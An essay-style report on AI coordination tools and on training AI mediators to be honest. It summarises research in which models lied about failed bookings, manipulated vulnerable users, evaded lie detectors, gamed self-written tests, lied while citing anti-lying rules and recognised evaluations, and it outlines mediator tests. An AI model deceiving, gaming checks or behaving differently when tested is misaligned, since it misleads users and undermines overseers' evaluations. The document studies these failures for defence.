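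On Polis, an online platform for large groups, people submit short statements of opinion, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the software arranges the votes in a grid of people and statements, compresses the grid to find the main ways people differ, and groups people who vote alike. It then looks for statements likely to win approval in every group.

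Suppose 100 residents discuss traffic, and their votes reveal one group of 80 and another of 20. A daily car ban has the support of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 74 people in all. A Saturday ban has the support of 70% of each group, or 70 people. A simple vote count would rank the daily ban first. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, which gives 0.09 for the daily ban and 0.49 for the Saturday ban, so it ranks the Saturday ban first. It does this without modelling why anyone dislikes the daily ban, whereas the Habermas Machine has to predict what people would think of statements they haven't seen yet.

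People can still steer the result. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, examines the influence of the developer, the convener and the participants. A convener chooses the question and can supply the opening statements, and anyone who never hears about the conversation cannot vote. An organised group could also flood it with votes. The main dangers are therefore exclusion and control of the agenda.

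### Proving a fact without giving away the data

Cryptography can stop an auctioneer from inventing a bid after seeing the real ones. In a commitment scheme, Birch scrambles its bid with a random key and publishes the result, which reveals nothing about the bid. Later Birch publishes the bid and the key, and anyone can repeat the scrambling and check that the results match. If every bidder commits before anyone reveals, the seller can't wait to see Birch's £10,000 and then make up a bid of £9,000.

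However, the seller can enter fake bids in advance. It might commit to £9,000, £12,000 and £15,000, then open only the £9,000 bid after seeing Birch's, so that Birch pays £4,000 more than the honest price. Ferreira and Weinberg proposed fining anyone who doesn't open a bid and giving the money to the winner. With a £3,000 fine, leaving two bids unopened would cost the seller £6,000, more than the £4,000 it gained. They proved that a large enough fine makes honesty the seller's best policy if extremely high valuations are rare enough, but that no fine does so in some other cases.

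A commitment proves that a number hasn't changed since someone sealed it, but not that it was true. Birch could seal a ceiling of £630,000 that its board had never set. Checking the board's decision requires someone to see its records, and Birch may not want to show them to Alder.

One possible solution is trusted hardware, a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it ran. Alder and Birch could enter their limits into such a chip, which would output either a settlement price or "no deal". They would still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some of these chips.

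An AI intermediary could answer more complicated questions. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes two organisations jointly hiring an AI auditor and agreeing on what it should find out. The auditor reads one side's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports its answers to both, along with whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. Its operator then deletes the data. Such an auditor could have told Alder that Birch's board had never set a ceiling, without revealing what the board did say. It would mostly compare claims with documents, though it would have to think about people's motives if Birch might have forged the minutes. Forethought considers this technology difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability.

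The tool could also become a means of surveillance, because answers that each reveal very little can together reveal a lot. If Alder could keep asking whether Birch's limit is above a figure of its choice, eight yes-or-no answers would narrow a limit between £600,000 and £900,000 to a range of about £1,200. The parties therefore have to restrict the number of questions as well as the data that leaves the system.

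Confidential verification would also help people who have something to hide. Cartels often break up because each member is tempted to undercut the agreed price in secret. An AI that read every member's invoices and reported only the cheats would hold the cartel together without the members exchanging records that a regulator might find. A thief demanding a ransom could use the same kind of proof to convince a company that he held its files.

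### Promises and threats

Verification matters most when people have made promises. In the monthly game between Alder and Birch, each firm earned 3 when both dealt fairly, but 5 if it alone cut corners. Suppose they sign a contract under which any firm that cuts corners pays the other 3. Cutting corners alone now earns 2, less than the 3 from dealing fairly. A firm that deals fairly while the other cuts corners gets 3 in compensation, more than the 1 it would earn by cutting corners too. Fair dealing is therefore best whatever the other firm does, as long as a court can tell when someone has cut corners. Neither firm has to understand or persuade the other, but both have to agree to the contract before it binds them.

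A one-sided commitment needs no such agreement. Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Before the talks, A has a program negotiate for it that cannot accept less than 90, and shows B the code. B can take 10 or nothing, so it takes 10, although an equal split would have given it 50. A told no lies and only needed to know that B prefers 10 points to none.

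If B does the same thing at the same time, the demands add up to 180 and both get nothing. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches newcomers about this problem under the name "commitment race". Whoever commits first has the advantage, so each side has a reason to bind itself before it learns anything about the other, including whether the other has already committed. AI might make the race worse, because a program may be able to prove that it can't back down, whereas a person always can. People sometimes punish such demands at their own expense, as volunteers did to extortionate players in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, but a program built only to maximise points would take the 10.

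One-sided promises can also be cooperative if they depend on what others do. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, some US states have promised to give their electoral votes to whoever wins the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state has to change its method alone.

Mutual consent doesn't make a commitment harmless either. The contract between Alder and Birch would work just as well between Alder and a rival pump maker if "dealing fairly" meant keeping prices high and "cutting corners" meant offering discounts. Both pump makers would gain, and Birch would pay more. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. The difference lies in how the agreement affects people who never signed it, and neither the contract nor the program that enforces it records those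 effects.

### Forethought's six sketches

Forethought describes six coordination technologies, including the confidential auditor, and lists them roughly from most to least achievable with present AI. The table adds a judgement of how much each one depends on modelling minds.

| Technology | What the AI would do | Modelling of minds | Misuse that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people and propose a decision | Moderate, to find terms that people will back | Participants who lie or slip instructions to the AI |
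| Automated negotiation | Bargain for each client through a neutral AI mediator | High, for the client and the other side | Collusion, and an advantage for whoever has the better AI |
| Easy arbitration | Read a contract, gather evidence and rule on a dispute | Some, to weigh conflicting accounts | Capture of the judge |
| Background networking | Match people who could help each other | Moderate, to learn what they want | Surveillance, or criminals finding each other |
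| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its records | Little | Leaks, or a scandal made out of ordinary errors |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping to a deal | Little, unless that party forges evidence | Secret cartels and plots |

Forethought is most worried about confidential tools, which could help price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters, and it thinks transparent facilitation has little potential for misuse. The shared-skills argument would lead us to expect almost the reverse, because a facilitator has to understand people, while a confidential monitor mostly reads records. A tool's secrecy may therefore be a better guide to some kinds of danger than its skill with people.

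Forethought adds two technologies that would support the others. The first is an AI delegate, which acts for a client and so has to know the client well. The second, "charter tech", would read an organisation's rules and forecast how people might exploit them. Charter tech needs a model of incentives more than of individual minds, but its list of loopholes would be as useful to someone planning to seize control of the organisation as to someone protecting it. For this reason, Forethought wants it to be widely accessible.

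Its case for going ahead is that the benefits are large, that society could use the same tools to coordinate against abuse, and that others will build them anyway with less care. The last point is a good reason to influence how people design these tools, but a weaker reason to develop them faster. A cartel needs only a few members with a shared interest, while there are many customers who might organise against it, and each would gain little. If both get better tools at the same time, the cartel may benefit first.

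All six technologies share a danger that was smaller in the older rule-based procedures. If one company's model acted as Alder's delegate, Birch's delegate, the mediator and the auditor, anyone who tampered with that model could rig the deal and then approve it. A misaligned model could do the same on its own. One safeguard is to run each case through several older, cheaper models as well and investigate when they disagree. This works less well if the models were trained on the same data and make the same mistakes.

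### Which tools favour cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether some abilities help cooperation more than coercion, and suggested a few candidates, including cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and commit nobody. They reasoned that people can ignore a channel that does them more harm than good, as the judge could ignore the prosecutor. But people have to notice the harm first, and participants in Costello and colleagues' study trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory with invented evidence. Cheap talk probably favours cooperation among parties who deal with each other often and keep track of what happened, but not in a single settlement like Alder's.

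They also suggested trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations. Trust alone doesn't favour cooperation, since swindlers need it too. Verification is a better candidate because it helps people prove true claims but not false ones. It can still help with paltering, since Birch could prove three convenient facts and leave out a fourth. Forethought's design reduces this problem by having both sides choose the questions.

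Their last candidate here was multilateral commitment, such as a contract, which they thought might favour cooperation more than a one-sided vow does. The two examples with points support this for the signatories. A contract protects a party less when it has no good alternative to signing, and it does not protect outsiders, such as a cartel's customers.

Auctions, blind bidding, adjusted winner, vote counting and sealed commitments have no manipulative counterpart of the kind the shared-skills argument requires. Designing a better auction doesn't make someone better at misleading people. These tools are instead vulnerable to dishonest operators, collusion and exclusion. Verification can serve surveillance and cartels, and one-sided commitments can serve extortion, without anyone modelling a mind in detail. AI delegates, facilitators and negotiating mediators still carry the risk that argument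 describes, because they work by understanding people. The first premise is therefore false for coordination in general, and so is the conclusion that every gain in coordination also makes manipulation easier.

Tools that do not model people have drawbacks, however. Blind bidding suits disputes that are only about money, and a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought it would not suit complex claims. With honest bids, it would have settled the pump dispute at £750,000, leaving each firm £150,000 better off than at trial. Each firm gained £50,000 more than that with the broker who asked questions and found out about the spare pumps.

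## Training AI mediators to be honest and non-manipulative

The broker could earn Alder and Birch that extra £50,000 each only because it understood both firms well enough to cheat them. Anyone who wants the extra money needs a mediator that has this skill and doesn't misuse it. Training might determine how a mediator uses the skill, even if nothing in the skill itself does, as the fourth premise of the shared-skills argument holds.

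### What an honest mediator must not do

Developers first have to decide what they mean by honesty. The simplest rule is to ban false statements. A checker can enforce this by comparing each sentence with the records, but the rule penalizes innocent mistakes as harshly as lies, and it allows paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

A ban on deception covers what an AI intends people to believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. It uses formal definitions by Francis Ward and colleagues that let testers check for intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been certain anyway. In one example, a defender may be strong or weak, and its rival wants to attack only a weak one. The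 defender always stands its ground, so it always looks strong. If the rival were certain to hold back, the defender would stand its ground only when it was strong, so it bluffs in order to prevent the attack.

The same check applies to the pump dispute. If Alder had been certain to accept £630,000, the AI would have had no reason to mention a ceiling, so it invented the ceiling to get Alder's signature. Intent in this sense need not involve a mind either, because it is defined only by behaviour. Ward (2025) similarly argues in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that people can describe an AI as having beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so is useful.

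A mediator must also keep confidences and not favour a side, duties that have little to do with truth. The table shows which of four actions each target rules out.

| Target | Inventing Birch's ceiling | Implying a ceiling with true remarks | Telling Alder Birch's real limit | Openly pushing a plan that suits Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
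| No intended false beliefs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No paltering | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No leaking of confidences | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No favouring of a side | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Neutrality forbids all four here only because each of them helps one firm. A mediator that lied equally to both would pass.

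Honesty and confidentiality can conflict. Suppose Alder asks whether £700,000 is Birch's limit. If the AI confirms the figure when it is right and declines to answer when it is wrong, then declining reveals that the figure is wrong. To protect Birch's confidence, the AI has to decline in the same words whether or not the figure is right. Developers who train only for openness may teach the AI to reveal confidential information.

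### Why rewarding approval teaches manipulation

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. A mediator trained this way will learn whatever makes people like its proposals, including hiding the drawbacks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly this can happen. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

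In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, the model advised simulated users with harmful habits, only 2% of whom would reward it for encouraging those habits. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged their habits, while treating everyone else properly. A mediator trained in this way might be honest with Alder's sceptical director but manipulate an anxious one, and its average score would not show the difference.

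Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on published safety tests. The researchers also had a stronger model veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

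All the users in these experiments were language models instructed to rate in particular ways, so the measured rates are weak evidence about real customers. But the incentive exists wherever approval is the reward. The Habermas Machine, which picks statements by predicted endorsement, has a milder form of this incentive because a group discussing its own opinions has fewer hidden facts to discover later.

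### Putting a price on deception

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for deception from the reward. The reward for a draft is then its predicted endorsement minus a penalty weight times its deception score, which comes from a lie detector. Suppose a mediator writes two drafts of a settlement. The accurate draft has a predicted endorsement of 0.62 and a deception score of 0.02. The other draft hides the cost of returning the faulty pumps, and has a predicted endorsement of 0.74 and a deception score of 0.40.

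With a weight of 0.2, the accurate draft scores 0.616 and the misleading one 0.66, so training favours the misleading one. The accurate draft scores higher only if the weight exceeds about 0.32, which is the gap in endorsement (0.12) divided by the gap in deception scores (0.38). The weight needed rises quickly as the detector gets worse.

| Detector's score for the misleading draft | Penalty weight needed |
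|---|---|
| 0.40 | More than 0.32 |
| 0.20 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.05 | More than 4 |
| 0.02 | No weight is enough |

Developers can't solve this by putting a huge weight on the deception score, because detectors also wrongly flag honest drafts. With a weight of 4, a frank draft with an endorsement of 0.70 and a mistaken deception score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.50. A bland draft with an endorsement of 0.55 and a deception score of zero gets 0.55, so the mediator would learn to say very little.

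Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models under a penalty of this kind in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They compiled 65,000 examples in which an assistant knows an awkward fact and someone asks about it. Their detector read the model's internal activations. The model received 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie.

A model that lied at random under these rules would gain from lying only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies. The trained models became deceptive at much higher detection rates. When the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the data, more than 85% of the models' answers were deceptive. When it caught 95%, only 8% were. A model that tries many answers during training can find the kinds of lie that the detector misses and tell only those.

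Training models on fixed pairs of answers, rather than on answers they generated themselves, also reduced deception, to fewer than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates. Keeping the model close to an honest earlier version helped too. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detectors. But they counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the facts given to the model, so a mediator trained this way could still learn to palter, or mislead people with true statements.

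A penalty on deception also does not prevent favouritism. Suppose Alder endorses one draft at 0.50 and Birch endorses it at 0.90, while both endorse a second draft at 0.65. The first draft scores higher if the reward is the average endorsement, but the second scores higher if the reward is the less satisfied party's endorsement. Tessler and colleagues describe a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that could use either rule. They warn that both rules compare the strength of different people's preferences, which may reward anyone who exaggerates.

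### Removing the reason to manipulate

Instead of catching manipulation, developers can try to design a reward that gives no credit for it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, illustrate their method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. Their method works in four steps:

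1. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the agent should not use it as a means to an end. Here it is the person's position.
2. They estimate how that part would develop if the agent took some harmless default action.
3. They score each possible action as if the delicate part had followed that course, whatever the agent actually did to it.
4. They train the agent on those scores.

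The agent now gains nothing by pushing the person into the river, because its score for the short way assumes that the person is still there. It goes the long way round, but takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident.

A mediator could need particular care with what each firm believes about its chances in court. Alder will not accept less than £600,000 because its lawyers put its chances at 50%. If the AI frightened Alder into thinking they were 40%, Alder's minimum would fall to £450,000 and it might settle for £500,000. The AI would get no credit for that settlement, because Alder would have refused the offer if it still believed its chances were 50%.

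However, the AI would also get no credit for correcting Birch's mistaken belief that Alder was short of cash, and correcting such mistakes is part of a good mediator's job. Developers would have to credit some changes of mind and not others, perhaps only those that an independent check of the records supports.

Removing an AI system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't always stop it from changing them. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt removed this incentive in a simulation of content recommendation, users' tastes changed less, with little loss of accuracy. Their tastes still changed because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations shifted tastes a little.

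A different method targets manipulation that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a model can learn long schemes that nobody understands. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained each step only on an overseer's judgement of how useful it looked for the future, made without seeing how things turned out. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass, but MONA did not.

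In the version of the pump dispute where the AI gradually made both firms dependent on it, the benefit came after two years, and MONA would not reward the early steps for it. But MONA can't stop a single misleading message that the overseer likes, and the AI still gains by misleading the overseer. The AI may also fail to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The rule against using outcomes has to be strict, because multi-step cheating could return when approval depended on results. A company would bring the problem back if it let its overseers approve whichever messages had led to signatures.

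### Written rules and training against scheming

Developers also write rules of conduct and train models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, and it counts false impressions created by technically true statements as deception. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Both companies wrote mainly for an assistant that serves one user at a time, so a mediator needs further rules on what it owes to two parties who disagree.

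In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how well a model can absorb such rules. They wanted to prevent scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Since current models rarely do this in a sustained way, they looked for "covert actions", such as lying, hiding what it did or strategically leaving out information. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by Apollo's chief executive, explains the method:

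1. The researchers wrote about a page of principles, beginning with a ban on lying and strategic deception.
2. They gave the model the principles along with tasks that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule.
3. They kept the attempts in which it behaved well and cited the principles in its reasoning.
4. They trained it to reproduce those attempts without seeing the principles.
5. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's actions but never scoring its reasoning, so that it had less cause to disguise what it was thinking.

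The training also included almost identical tasks that the model could complete honestly, so that it couldn't pass by refusing everything. A mediator would need the same kind of practice, because it could otherwise avoid misleading anyone by declining every difficult dispute.

The researchers then tested two OpenAI models in 26 environments that covered more kinds of misconduct than the training had, including sabotage. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. They counted only cases in which the model's reasoning showed clear intent, and a looser count would roughly double the figures. In some of the remaining failures, the model cited the principle against lying and then lied, and on rare occasions it invented a principle requiring it to lie.

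A thirtyfold fall is strong evidence that training can change how a model uses an ability, because the method did not aim to remove the ability to deceive. But the models might have learned either not to deceive or to recognize tests of deception and behave well in them.

### When the model knows it is a test

The share of cases in which o3's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment at least doubled, to about 5%. That is too small to explain most of the improvement. Ordinary training raised the rate from 2% to 20.6% during one long run of another OpenAI model, which had no safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 54% of cases on the strictest measure and 80% on a looser one.

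In July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. According to the news site Forkast, Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Anthropic models by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI asked afterwards whether the conversation had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised one 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

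Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. In the anti-scheming study, by contrast, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI also cautioned, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

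Examining a model's internals may help. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model studied represented tests and real use differently at some stage of its processing. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Alder and Birch could not do this with a mediator they reach through a website, but an auditor with access to the model's internals could.

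### Four tests for a mediator

General tests of deception don't cover everything a mediator can do wrong, so testers should also stage disputes.

Testers can swap the parties, as in the check on a mediator's fixed habits, by giving Alder's name and history to Birch and Birch's to Alder. They need enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. If settlements typically vary by £50,000 from run to run, 100 runs in each arrangement will show a tilt of £20,000 fairly clearly, since chance alone would usually produce a gap of about £7,000 or less. The swap can miss a bias towards a role, such as favouring whoever owes the money. Testers can look for that bias by comparing the average settlement with the midpoint between the two firms' limits, which is £750,000 in the pump dispute.

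After a settlement, testers can tell each party how the mediator influenced it, including what the mediator emphasised, what it delayed and why, and then ask whether the party still agrees. The test relies on people objecting to manipulation once they see it. The account should describe the mediator's methods without revealing confidences, because if Alder learned that Birch would have paid £900,000, it would want more money even if the mediator had been honest. Some parties will regret any deal, so testers need to compare the results with those for a mediator they know to be honest.

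The mediator may misreport its own methods, so testers should check its account against the transcript. Training might improve these accounts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit simple errors also became more willing to report hidden objectives. But those objectives came from instructions in the conversation, and a model might be unable to describe an objective it had absorbed through training.

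Testers can check confidentiality by planting a secret. In half the runs, Birch privately tells the mediator that it could pay £850,000, and in the other half £720,000. Alder tries to find out which. Someone who reads only Alder's side of the conversation guesses the figure. If those guesses are right about half the time, the mediator has leaked nothing. The testers should stop each run before the AI proposes a price, because an offer of £800,000 would legitimately reveal that Birch can pay at least that much. This test matters because many of the models in Rocca and colleagues' word game treated private knowledge as shared.

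The last test gives the mediator a biased instruction, such as a note from the operator that Birch's parent company is an important customer and should leave satisfied. A good mediator would refuse to favour Birch, or tell both firms about the note. A mediator that quietly moves the price in Birch's favour fails, even if every sentence it writes is true. Testers should vary the strength of the wording, because Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in a model's instructions significantly affected how much it deceived. GPT-5 deceived less than o3, but it still broke explicit promises and gave auditors false measurements in some tests.

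A model might recognise any of these as a test, particularly one that opens with a suspicious note about an important customer. Real disputes that people have already settled, with the names changed and the irrelevant details left in, would be harder to recognise as tests.

### What honesty costs and how easily it comes undone

An honest mediator will sometimes lose a deal that a lie would have closed, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some of these losses are unavoidable. To estimate the cost, suppose that endorsement of each invented draft equals the chance that both firms sign it. Over 100 disputes like Alder's, the accurate draft produces 62 settlements and the misleading one produces 74. Each settlement saves £300,000 in legal costs, so the 12 lost settlements cost the firms £3.6 million. But firms that sign the misleading draft also bear the cost it hides. If that cost is a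 real loss averaging more than about £49,000 per settlement, the misleading draft leaves the firms worse off overall than the accurate one.

Even when a lie would leave the firms slightly better off, it puts later deals at risk. Birch told the AI about its need for spare pumps because it thought the AI was neutral. Firms that expect a mediator to mislead them for their own good will tell it less, and it will find fewer bargains that depend on such information.

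A more serious objection is that honesty training leaves the skill in place, so further training can undo the honesty training, just as Costello and colleagues trained away GPT-4o's safeguards. This may happen even when no one intends it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to write insecure computer code. Afterwards, the model gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none. The same paper reports that Hu and colleagues found that making 1% of the training examples misaligned could reduce honest behaviour by more than 20%.

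A company that trained an honest mediator on transcripts from its best negotiators might therefore make the mediator less honest without meaning to, especially if those negotiators bluffed. Developers who keep control of a model can limit who retrains it and repeat the tests after every change. They can't do this for an open model once people have downloaded it. Alder can learn little from a good test result in March about the mediator it uses in June, unless someone can show that it is the same model with the same instructions.
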